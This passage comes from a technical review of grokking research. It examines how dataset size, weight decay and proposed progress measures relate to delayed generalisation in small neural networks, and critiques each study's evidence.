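Below the threshold, at least one error appears in none of the equations, so μ is zero and the network never generalises. Above it, more examples raise μ on average. In trained networks, generalisation time followed this trend but not the exact predictions, which leave out the time the decoder takes to learn. The theory also does not include memorisation time, so it predicts when the network generalises but not how long the delay is.

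### Equally efficient circuits

Varma and colleagues derive a critical dataset size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. It exists because extra examples make only the memorising circuit less efficient. Below that size, weight decay favours memorisation, however long training continues. The strength of the weight decay should affect how fast the network changes, but not the critical size.

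This theory predicts that a network can lose an ability it already has. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs of addition modulo 113 and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The fall occurred around a sharp threshold in subset size, which hardly changed with weight decay. The researchers found similar losses on other tasks. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks lost theirs while training only on examples they had already seen.

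The experiment also supports this theory over the one based on embeddings. Removing examples leaves fewer equations, and an orderly embedding still satisfies all of them. The simplified loss therefore stays at zero, so its gradient wouldn't move the network away from the general solution. Something else, such as weight decay, has to move it.

Varma and colleagues looked for the partial generalisation that this theory allows near the critical size by training 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, about 12% to 16% of the table. At least six clearly ended at an intermediate accuracy, and many others stayed at one for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs rose to about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the networks that ended at an intermediate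 accuracy would also have generalised fully with more training. They argue that the embedding theory can't explain partial generalisation, but that theory also allows intermediate accuracy when the equations fix only some of the embeddings.

However, a network evidently needs less data to keep the general solution than to find it, so the critical size isn't a single number. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept, and leave open why generalisation time rises so steeply as the amount of data shrinks.

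### A linear model with an exact solution

The delay can depend on the amount of data even in a linear model, which has no competing circuits or learned embeddings. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2024) derives the delay for a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of d independent, normally distributed inputs. The model is trained by gradient descent without weight decay on N examples, whose correct answers come from another weighted sum of the same inputs. The delay depends mainly on the ratio r = d/N.

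The reason is that a limited training set covers some directions in the input space better than others. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs along a direction. The squared error in the model's weights along that direction shrinks as e^(−4ηνt), so the model learns poorly covered directions slowly. Up to a constant factor, the two losses are averages over all directions:

training loss ≈ average of ν · e^(−4ηνt)

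test loss ≈ average of e^(−4ηνt)

An error in a direction with small ν hardly affects the training loss, because the training inputs barely vary along it. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same error adds fully to the test loss.

For large d and N, random matrix theory shows that ν lies between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)². With many examples per input, every ν is close to 1 and the two losses fall together. As r approaches 1, the smallest ν approaches zero. Late in training, the slowest directions dominate and both losses fall at the same rate, but the test loss remains larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². The delay is the time needed to make up that factor:

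delay ≈ −ln(1 − √r) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, the values Levi and colleagues used in their main simulations.

| Training examples | r | Test loss divided by training loss | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 12 | 716 |
| 1,111 | 0.9 | 380 | 56,000 |
| 1,010 | 0.99 | 40,000 | 10,500,000 |

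Cutting the training set from 10,000 examples to 2,000 adds fewer than 700 steps to the delay, while cutting it from 1,111 to 1,010 adds about ten million. The formula assumes a very strict accuracy threshold, and a looser one shortens the delay. Simulations by Levi and colleagues agreed closely with their calculations.

With fewer examples than inputs and no weight decay, the test loss levels off above zero. Only weight decay can reduce the remaining errors, as in the ridge regression model of Xu and colleagues. They rightly criticise the earlier analysis by Levi and colleagues for lacking formal guarantees and assuming normally distributed data. They also say that it leaves out weight decay, but Levi and colleagues include it in an extension of their basic model.

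Adding inputs without adding examples also raises the ratio r. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports that adding irrelevant input dimensions can create a delay on algorithmic tasks, which is consistent with the linear model.

Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct when its squared error is below a limit ε. Accuracy then passes 95% when the loss falls to ε/4, and nothing else changes in the model at that moment. They conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artefact of the measure rather than a change from memorisation to understanding. They don't extend this conclusion to every case of delayed generalisation. Their model has no counterpart to the rotation circuit, and its test loss only falls, whereas the held-out loss in Power and colleagues' division run rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling.

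### Why more data doesn't reveal the cause

More data brings generalisation forward in all of these theories, but for different reasons. It may determine the embedding, make memorisation less efficient or cover the input space more evenly. *Omnigrok* (Liu et al.) attributes the effect to the weight norm. An experiment that ends the plateau by adding data therefore can't show which explanation is correct. It can't even show that the network has changed its method, because the plateau also disappears in the linear model, whose method stays the same.

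Truong and colleagues found almost the same norm at generalisation for data fractions from 30% to 65%, so extra data probably changed how soon their networks reached that norm, not the norm itself. Removing data after generalisation, as Varma and colleagues did, is a better test of the theories because they predict different results. Another approach is to vary the content of the data independently of the number of examples.

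### Facts and what follows from them

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this with invented facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Their main dataset had 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. Two atomic facts can imply an inferred one. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, then tested it on other inferred facts.

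With 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact, training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. Held-out accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then, and it took about 50 times as many steps to become almost perfect. Higher ratios of inferred to atomic facts made generalisation faster. At a ratio of 18, held-out accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy levelled off, so there was no plateau.

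Wang and colleagues then kept the ratio at 9 and varied the size of the dataset by changing the number of entities. The gap between the training and held-out curves stayed about the same in epochs, and they conclude that the distribution of the data matters and its size doesn't. But the gap grew with the dataset when measured in steps, because a larger dataset takes more steps per epoch.

Holding the ratio constant also holds the data fraction constant. Each entity has 20 facts, and Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the atomic facts out of the inferred training examples, so each remaining atomic fact can lead to about 19 inferred ones. A ratio of 18 therefore means training on about 95% of the possible inferred facts, and a ratio of 7.2 means training on about 38%. Their result is compatible with the curves of Power and colleagues, who also varied the share of a complete table used for training,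 but it counts against the idea that the critical size is a fixed number of examples.

Circuit efficiency can explain why the ratio of inferred to atomic facts matters here. A memorising circuit has to store every atomic and every inferred fact. The general circuit looks up one fact and then another, so it stores each atomic fact at most twice. With nine inferred facts for each atomic fact, memorisation requires ten stored facts per atomic fact and the general circuit no more than two. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so the general circuit's relative advantage stays the same. When the task is addition with a fixed modulus, extra examples increase only the amount that memorisation has to store, so the number of examples does matter.

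Longer training can't make up for some gaps in the data. After 2 million steps, the network had not learned to combine the 5% of atomic facts that were missing from the inferred training examples. It looks up the second fact in its upper layers, which store only the facts that came second in those examples. When the task was to compare the attributes of two entities, the network did succeed with facts it had seen only on their own.

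### Adding synthetic facts to real questions

Real collections of facts often have too few links for a high ratio of two-step conclusions to atomic facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) calculate that in a large random network of facts, this ratio can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. They put it at only about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. To raise it, they had a language model generate more atomic facts and more questions.

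They trained a transformer of the same design from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps. The table gives its accuracy on questions that require facts no training question had used.

| Task | Ratio | Training examples | Accuracy without added data | Accuracy with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.5 to 8 | 180 to 9,000 | 59% | 96% |
| Composition | 0.5 to 6.25 | 300 to 5,800 | 3% | 7% |

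The comparison questions ask, for example, whether two places are in the same country. Guessing would get about half of them right, so 59% is a poor score and 96% a large improvement. Composition questions chain facts together, for example by asking for the nationality of someone's spouse. The network got 93% of these right when the facts had appeared in other training questions, but almost none when they hadn't. Wang and colleagues found the same difference between the two tasks. The 95% to 100% accuracy in the abstract therefore applies to comparison questions, not to multi-step questions in general.

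The added data made generalisation possible within the training budget, but a speed-up can't be calculated because the network trained without that data fitted its training set and never improved on new questions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the amount of data, because the comparison set became 50 times larger while its ratio rose 16-fold. Abramov and colleagues report the best of three seeds, with a variation of one or two percentage points. When they replaced the short facts with full Wikipedia paragraphs, the gains on new combinations were modest.

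They also claim that false synthetic facts can help by pushing the network to rely on relations instead of memorised answers. Their main experiments don't compare adding true facts with adding false ones, so they don't test this claim.

### Is there a critical size for text?

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the minimum amount of training data needed to generalise, which they call the critical size, on modular addition and on film and business reviews. The "language models" in the title are mostly one-layer transformers trained from scratch. On addition modulo 113, networks trained on 1,000 or 1,500 examples stayed below 50% held-out accuracy. Generalisation took about 3,500 steps at the critical size and about 500 with more data, roughly as long as memorisation.

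Zhu and colleagues had to induce the delay on the review tasks, using initial weights ten times the usual size and a weight decay of only 0.01. On the IMDb film reviews, accuracy stayed near 50% for about 350,000 steps and then rose to about 87%. More data improved accuracy but hardly shortened the wait, which was still around 400,000 steps when the dataset exceeded the supposed critical size. Memorisation took longer as the data grew.

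On Yelp business reviews, the delay appeared when the network trained on 10% of the data, while with larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together. Using 10% lowered final accuracy by only about five percentage points, which is a gradual decline rather than a threshold below which the network can only memorise. A sharp critical size is less likely for text because a review classifier can gradually learn many partly reliable clues, whereas a rule such as modular addition is either right for nearly all pairs or useless.

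The effect of network size on the critical dataset size is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks needed more data on the film reviews. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports the opposite for modular addition, where larger networks reached near-perfect accuracy with less data. The second result fits Song and Ye's finding that larger networks generalise sooner, since a network that generalises sooner can do so with less data before its training budget runs out. The film-review result may depend on the enlarged initial weights, and repeating the test with ordinary weights would show whether it does.

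## Do measures of the learned mechanism improve before test accuracy does?

During the plateau, held-out accuracy barely moves, so it can't show whether a network is getting closer to generalising. Researchers have looked for progress measures, quantities that change steadily during training while held-out accuracy is still flat. Nanda and colleagues also require a causal link between the measure and the later jump in accuracy. On modular arithmetic, several measures change long before the jump. The evidence for a causal link is weaker, and an early change rarely helps forecast when the jump will come.

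### Following the rotation circuit

Nanda and colleagues built two measures from the rotation circuit they had found in their network for addition modulo 113. To measure how much an earlier version of the network relied on the finished circuit's five frequencies, they calculated that version's scores for all 12,769 input pairs and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves of different frequencies.

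The restricted loss is the loss when everything is set to zero except a constant and the waves that the circuit uses, which are the cosines and sines of w(a + b) at the five key frequencies. A low restricted loss means that the circuit alone could answer the questions.

The excluded loss is instead the loss on the training pairs after only the five key frequencies are removed. A memorising solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five barely raises its loss. If the network is using the circuit to answer its training pairs, removing them raises the loss much more. The excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of on memorised answers.

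In the main run, the two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit grew for 8,000 epochs while the held-out loss stayed flat. The network still got unseen pairs wrong, presumably because its memorising parts added arbitrary scores that outweighed the circuit's. Once the circuit works, weight decay removes the less efficient memorising parts. Accuracy jumps during this clean-up, when the general solution is already in place. The squared weight norm fits this account, since it fell gradually while the circuit formed and steeply during clean-up.

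The excluded loss did not rise in a run that had no weight decay and never generalised. A useful indicator should behave this way, but Nanda and colleagues show this for only one seed.

The restricted loss can't be used as a forecast because calculating it requires knowing the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues read these off the finished network, and networks with other settings ended up with different ones. They also tracked how unevenly the weights were spread over all the frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones will matter. But this measure rose only slowly before clean-up and sharply during it, so its clearest change came too late to give much warning. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

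Similar measures can be computed during training, without a finished network, but only if the experimenter already knows the correct rule. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, and splits the network's output into a part that matches the checkerboard and a remainder.

### Hidden progress on parity

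*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of a progress measure in a study of the sparse parity problem. Each input is a string of n bits, and the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which bits matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible triples. A guess with even one wrong bit predicts the answer no better than chance, so a learner that tries out triples can't tell from its accuracy when it is nearly right.

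Many kinds of networks nevertheless solved small versions of this problem. Their error usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell quickly. In the main experiments, the network received new examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise. The plateau therefore appeared in the training error too. Barak and colleagues also saw delayed generalisation when they trained on small fixed sets of examples.

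None of a million training runs succeeded near the start. This is evidence against the idea that training wanders at random until it finds the right bits, because a random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have succeeded almost immediately. Runs that began with the same weights but received different examples took similar times, so the time depended mainly on the initial weights.

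Barak and colleagues prove that simple networks make steady progress. From the start of training, the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, a difference they call a Fourier gap, and training gradually amplifies the relevant bits. For an idealised network, they prove that the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time before the problem is solved, so a network can make continual progress while its error curve is flat.

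This is encouraging for forecasting, since an event whose timing depends mostly on the initial weights should be predictable in principle. But calculating the Fourier gap requires knowing which bits are relevant, which is what the network is being trained to learn.

### Distances between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, a single-author preprint, proposes a measure that requires no knowledge of the circuit. ILDR stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. It uses the lists of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, just before the final scores, and groups the held-out examples by their correct answer. Each group, or class, has an average position, its centre. The ratio is

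ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own centre)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the squared distance between centres averages 16 and the scatter within classes is 8, the ratio is 2. If the scatter then shrinks to 2, the ratio rises to 8. A network that has learned addition modulo 97 should represent 60 + 50 and 6 + 7 similarly, because both give 13, even if it never trained on either pair.

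The ratio has to be measured on held-out examples, because a high ratio on training examples might only show that the network has memorised them. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), earlier research found that neural collapse, in which examples of the same class contract to a single point, can occur during memorisation.

In the main test, a one-layer transformer learned multiplication modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs, with eight seeds. Golwala recorded the ratio at step 3,000 as a baseline and raised an alarm when it exceeded 2.5 times that value. Golwala also set two alarms for comparison, one for when the weight norm fell below 75% of its baseline and one for when a running average of the gradient fell below half of its baseline. The running average is the one from Grokfast, but it did not affect training here. The table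 gives each alarm's lead time before held-out accuracy passed 95%. Negative numbers mean the alarm came afterwards.

| Signal | Mean lead (steps) | Standard deviation | Seeds with an alarm before generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILDR | 950 | 250 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight norm | −450 | 200 | 0 of 8 |
| Smoothed gradient | −1,862 | 3,532 | 3 of 8 |

All three early alarms from the smoothed gradient came at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline. An unusually high reading at step 3,000 probably caused them, rather than the approach of generalisation. The weight norm may have lagged because of the 75% threshold. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the norm was already falling while the circuit formed, so a less strict threshold might have given an early warning.

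The weight norm did give early warning on S5, the task of combining permutations of five objects. In a single run with a larger transformer, the ILDR alarm went off at step 5,400, the norm alarm at 7,600 and the gradient alarm at 7,700, while the network generalised at step 20,200. ILDR therefore gave 14,800 steps of warning and the norm 12,600. Golwala writes that the other signals came around step 12,500, some 7,000 steps after ILDR, but that figure is their lead time. They came about 2,200 steps after ILDR.

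A longer lead isn't necessarily more useful. After an ILDR alarm, generalisation followed within about 400 steps in one run on addition, after 2,900 steps on division and after 14,800 on S5. Someone who sees the alarm on a new task wouldn't know how soon to expect generalisation.

The alarm gave no lead when the network trained on 40% or 50% of the pairs. Golwala attributes this to the plateau disappearing when data are plentiful. But the test couldn't have detected a useful lead, because these networks generalised at steps 3,000 and 3,100 and no alarm could go off until after the baseline at step 3,000.

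### How early is the alarm?

The published leads measure the time until accuracy passes 95%, but accuracy starts to rise before that. In Golwala's five-seed test of early stopping, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 35%, 32%, 37%, 7% and 99%. Guessing would give about 1%, so accuracy had already left the plateau in every run. The ratio may start to rise earlier, but the alarm seems to go off at about the time accuracy begins to rise.

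This matters because ILDR requires held-out examples with known answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy on them and raise an alarm at, say, 5%. Golwala doesn't compare ILDR with this alternative, which takes much less computation. The same figures undermine the claim that stopping at the alarm saves 18.6% of training, because four of the five stopped networks got most held-out examples wrong.

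ILDR does help somewhat to predict timing on a familiar task. Over the eight seeds, the generalisation time had a standard deviation of about 470 steps. Forecasting generalisation 950 steps after each alarm, which is the average lead, would give errors with a standard deviation of 250 steps. That figure is optimistic because the average lead comes from the same eight runs. Also, an alarm that goes off when accuracy is already rising should predict fairly well when it will reach 95%.

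Golwala also used the alarm to trigger changes in the learning rate or the weight decay. The table gives the results for three seeds, again on multiplication modulo 97.

| Change at the alarm | Mean generalisation time (steps) |
|---|---|
| None | 5,567 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 4,900 |
| Weight decay three times higher | 5,000 |
| Both | 5,000 |
| Weight decay ten times lower | 16,267 |
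| Learning rate ten times lower | 14,000 on one seed, more than 20,000 on two |

Golwala calls this "bidirectional control" and takes it as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. A simpler explanation is that both settings affect the length of the plateau, regardless of ILDR. After the alarm, the ordinary runs took another 900 steps on average to generalise, and those with a tenth of the weight decay took 11,600, about 13 times as long. This is roughly the tenfold increase expected if the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay. Making the same changes at other times would show whether they have a different effect at the alarm, but Golwala didn't try this.

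It is also unclear how long the changes lasted. Golwala states that the settings returned to normal after 500 steps. But such a short reduction could hardly delay generalisation by more than 10,000 steps, so the lower settings probably stayed in place.

### Neurons that settle on the same frequency

A June 2026 preprint by Sivasankar reported that neurons synchronise on a shared frequency before the network generalises, and described this as a causal precursor. Sivasankar has since withdrawn both that claim and the claim that synchronisation is a good predictor. The revised version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), explains that the original intervention changed weight decay after synchronisation and never changed synchronisation itself. Golwala's interventions have the same weakness.

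The measure averages each neuron's activity over all inputs with the same answer, giving each neuron a profile with one number per possible answer. A Fourier transform finds the strongest frequency in each profile, and the score depends on how many neurons share the most common strongest frequency. The score is 0 if the neurons agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they all agree. A network counts as synchronised when the score stays at 0.5 or above for 500 steps.

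The answers must be listed in the right order for a wave to be recognisable. For multiplication, that order follows the powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counting from zero. For example, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, so their product is at position 5, which holds 5. The usual Fourier waves apply in this order because multiplication has become addition.

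Sivasankar trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, and read the same profiles in different orders. With the answers in the powers order, 49 networks synchronised before they generalised, compared with only two in ordinary numerical order. Even untrained networks score higher in the powers order. But when each order's score had to rise equally far above its own untrained level, the powers order's score still did so first in at least 16 of 20 networks at each modulus. A flat score can therefore mean that the network has learned nothing yet, or that the experimenter is using the wrong order.

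Synchronisation is a poor guide to when generalisation will happen. Sivasankar also trained 120 networks on combining the elements of six mathematical groups, including S5, which brought the total to 180 runs on nine tasks. Of these runs, 179 generalised. Memorisation came before generalisation in all 179, and on every task its average lead was longer than that of synchronisation. Judged by how early it comes, reaching 99% training accuracy would be a better precursor than synchronisation. On S5, half of the networks synchronised before they had memorised their training data.

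The correlation between synchronisation time and generalisation time was only 0.18 within tasks. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two varied more across seeds than the generalisation time itself, so always predicting the task's average generalisation time would be more accurate than adding the average gap to the synchronisation time. Sivasankar suggests that the remaining delay depends on how quickly weight decay removes the memorised solution, which agreement between neurons doesn't measure. This explanation fits the clean-up phase described by Nanda and colleagues.

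The network's accuracy may not depend mainly on the measured layer. In one earlier network for modular addition, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

### Synergy between neurons

Information theory offers a measure that uses neither a known circuit nor the correct answers. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, look for synergy, which is information that several neurons carry together but not separately. Redundancy is information that they share. The balance between the two is called O-information. For n variables Z₁ to Zₙ it is

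Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe the variables. A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one that synergy does.

If three bits are always equal, one bit describes them all, so every entropy in the formula is 1 and Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1. If instead two bits are random and the third shows whether they differ, any two determine the remaining one, but no single bit reveals anything about another. The entropy is then 2 for all three bits together, 2 for any pair and 1 for each bit, so Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1.

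Clauw and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs for training and five seeds at each setting. They sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activity and calculated Ω for every combination of groups. They took the lowest value as the synergy and the highest as the redundancy.

With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy started low, rose to an early peak and fell. It rose rapidly a second time before generalisation, then declined as held-out accuracy improved. Clauw and colleagues interpret the early peak as a first attempt to combine features into a general solution, and the later decline as the removal of unnecessary connections. With a weight decay of 2, synergy peaked only once and generalisation followed directly.

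Clauw and colleagues propose that an early peak predicts whether a network will generalise. The peak appeared at weight decays of 0.1 and 2, where the networks generalised, and was missing at 10 and 50, where they did not. This is an easy test to pass because the two higher settings are so extreme. With a learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and a weight decay of 50 reverses the weights' signs. Such networks probably can't even memorise, so ordinary training accuracy might have distinguished them just as well. Networks with unsuitable initial weights also lacked a lasting peak and failed to generalise. That result is more informative, but it covers only a couple of settings. They say that the idea needs to be tested on more models and with statistical tests.

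The way they estimate entropy also weakens the claim to measure collective behaviour. They describe the transformed data with a normal distribution, which depends only on the correlations between pairs of variables. The method would therefore miss a relation like the one in the example with Ω = −1, where every pair is uncorrelated.

To test for a causal role, they extracted the most synergistic neurons and trained them alone. The network extracted from the runs with a weight decay of 2 generalised in fewer epochs than the full one. However, in the settings where synergy rose directly, networks made from the remaining neurons didn't perform very differently, so the experiment doesn't show that the synergistic neurons were special.

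### Knowledge, cost and false alarms

These measures differ most in what an experimenter has to know before using them.

| Measure | Needed beforehand | Main calculation | Tests on runs that never generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Frequencies of the finished circuit | Fourier transform of the scores for all pairs | One run without weight decay |
| Synchronisation | The task's mathematical structure and all its answers | Fourier transform of each neuron's profile | One run out of 180 |
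| ILDR | Held-out examples with answers | Distances between and within classes | None |
| Synergy | Sample inputs, without answers | O-information for about 1,000 combinations of groups | A few settings |

The circuit measures have the clearest meaning. If the restricted loss falls, a known method of addition is getting better. But someone has to discover the method first, which Nanda and colleagues describe as a lot of manual work on a small network with a single task. Measuring synergy requires none of this work, but a peak in synergy doesn't show what the neurons are computing. Synergy is also hard to measure at larger scales because each additional group of neurons doubles the number of combinations.

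ILDR is between the two in generality. It should work for any task with distinct classes and several held-out examples in each, though Golwala notes that its behaviour with very many classes is unknown. One measurement took 136 milliseconds, about 41 times as long as a training step, so measuring every 100 steps adds about 41% to the training time. Measuring the weight norm takes a tenth as long as a training step. Golwala chose the thresholds for all the alarms using a single seed and didn't test how the results change with other thresholds.

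*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that its general measures of a network's representations reveal hidden progress on parity, modular addition and group tasks without any analysis of the solution. It acknowledges that these measures are harder to interpret than the circuit measures.

Finding the right circuit in a network doesn't guarantee that the network generalises. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers that combine two facts, like those of Wang and colleagues. It found that the transformers used the same circuit, which looks up one fact and then the other, whether or not they had generalised late. Further training extended the circuit to more of the facts that the network had memorised. A measure that only detects the circuit would not show how many of these facts it covers.

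The most important missing evidence is how often these signals give false alarms. If researchers test a signal only on runs that generalise, every alarm before the jump counts as a success, even if the signal would also have gone off in a run that never generalised. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which scores its forecasts for false alarms, reports that one of its promising indicators failed when retested.

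*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* comes closest to such a test for measures of learned structure. Of its 95 runs, 51 generalised within 50,000 epochs. Howe measured the share of the embedding's strength in its eight strongest frequencies, and how much more similar held-out examples were within a class than between classes. Every run that generalised had first passed a low threshold on at least one measure (a frequency share of 45% or a similarity gap of 0.05). No run reached a frequency share of 80% without generalising.

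These results suggest a trade-off between early warning and false alarms. Howe describes a stalled run that passed the lower threshold, ending with a frequency share of 54%, but did not generalise in time and ended with a held-out accuracy of 28%. The higher threshold avoided such false alarms but gave little warning, because accuracy jumped at about the time the measures finished rising. Howe doesn't report how many of the 44 unsuccessful runs passed the lower thresholds, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

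## Do loss curves and weight statistics give early warning?

Circuit measures and ILDR require either knowledge of the correct rule or held-out examples with known answers. Other proposed signals need only the training data and the network. Researchers can calculate them from the training loss, gradients, weights or internal representations, even when nobody knows what the network should learn. These signals are harder to interpret because they may respond to memorisation or the optimiser instead of progress on the general rule.

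### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* that the loss of networks that generalise late often oscillates. They proposed using early oscillations to decide which runs to continue, since finding suitable settings otherwise means training every candidate for thousands of steps.

A Fourier transform splits the loss curve into waves of different frequencies. Their measure, called activity, adds up the squared strengths of these waves:

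activity = ∫ |F(ω)|² dω

where F(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. They first filter out the average level and the smooth downward trend, so a loss that falls smoothly scores close to zero and one that swings up and down scores high. By a standard theorem, the result is proportional to the variance of the filtered curve.

It is unclear which frequencies Notsawo and colleagues' filter should keep. They describe the measure as the strength of low-frequency oscillations and remove the trend with a low-pass filter, but such a filter keeps the slowest parts of a curve, including its trend. Anyone repeating the test would have to choose a filter.

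The main test used a two-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs in addition modulo 97, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. It compared the activity over the first 400 steps with held-out accuracy at step 10,000. Heat maps of the two show similar patterns, as they do at other data fractions. In one successful run, the network had memorised its training data by step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so a correct forecast at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps early.

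However, Notsawo and colleagues don't give a cut-off for the activity, a success rate or a false-alarm rate. In a blog post, also called *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, they describe the correlation as strong but give no figure for it. The heat maps could also look alike because learning rate and weight decay affect both quantities. High learning rates, for example, increased the oscillations without producing generalisation. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed would show whether the oscillations add any information beyond the settings.

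Some of the failed runs may also have been too short. They used successful runs to fit generalisation time as a function of the data fraction, and gave up on a run 1,000 steps after the fitted time. For addition with half of the pairs, the fitted time is about 1,500 steps, so the rule would have stopped their own example at about step 2,500, but it generalised at step 7,000. The rule ignores the learning rate and the weight decay, which also affect how long generalisation takes.

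They explain the oscillations by the shape of the loss, which they picture as a steep-sided valley with a nearly flat floor. In a direction with curvature h, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.01 and h = 1, the distance shrinks by only 1% per step. With h = 190, the factor is −0.9, so each step moves the weights to the opposite side of the valley. Above h = 200, the jumps grow and the loss rises. On this account, the network has memorised its training data once it reaches the valley floor, and generalises only after moving slowly along the floor to a better solution.

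Notsawo and colleagues connect these oscillations to the slingshot effect, a cycle of loss spikes that Thilak and colleagues described in 2022. The weight norm grows before each spike and levels off afterwards. Thilak and colleagues reported that late generalisation happens almost only at the start of a slingshot, which would make a loss spike a natural early warning.

Later results count against using these spikes as an early warning. When Notsawo and colleagues limited the length of the gradient, the spikes shrank and the networks still generalised, though later. When Barron and colleagues corrected the rounding error that caused similar spikes, their networks generalised sooner. Their comparison used weight decay, so spikes might still matter without it, but a signal that depends on a rounding error can disappear when someone improves the code.

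### When the order of two steps matters

Training on one batch of examples and then another can lead to different weights than training on them in the opposite order. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, a single-author preprint, uses the size of this difference as a warning signal. Let θ_AB be the weights after a gradient step on batch A followed by one on batch B, and θ_BA the weights after the same steps in reverse order. The commutator defect is

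D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting point.

Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 1, the gradient on batch A always equals the weight, the gradient on batch B is always 3, and η is 0.1. Training on A and then B takes the weight from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.6. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.7 and then to 0.63. The difference is 0.03, and dividing it by the product of the step lengths from the starting weight, 0.1 and 0.3, gives a defect of 1. If both gradients were constant, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero.

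For small steps, the defect is approximately

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖)

where H_A and H_B contain the second derivatives of the two losses, which describe their curvature. Xu treats the defect as a measure of curvature. But each term in the numerator contains one gradient and the denominator contains two, so the defect also rises if the gradients shrink while the curvature stays the same. Gradients do shrink after memorisation, which could account for part of the rise.

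Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In the main experiment, Xu trained a two-layer transformer on each of four operations modulo 97, using half of the pairs and three seeds per operation. In all 12 runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps. The networks took about 1,900 to 3,400 steps to generalise.

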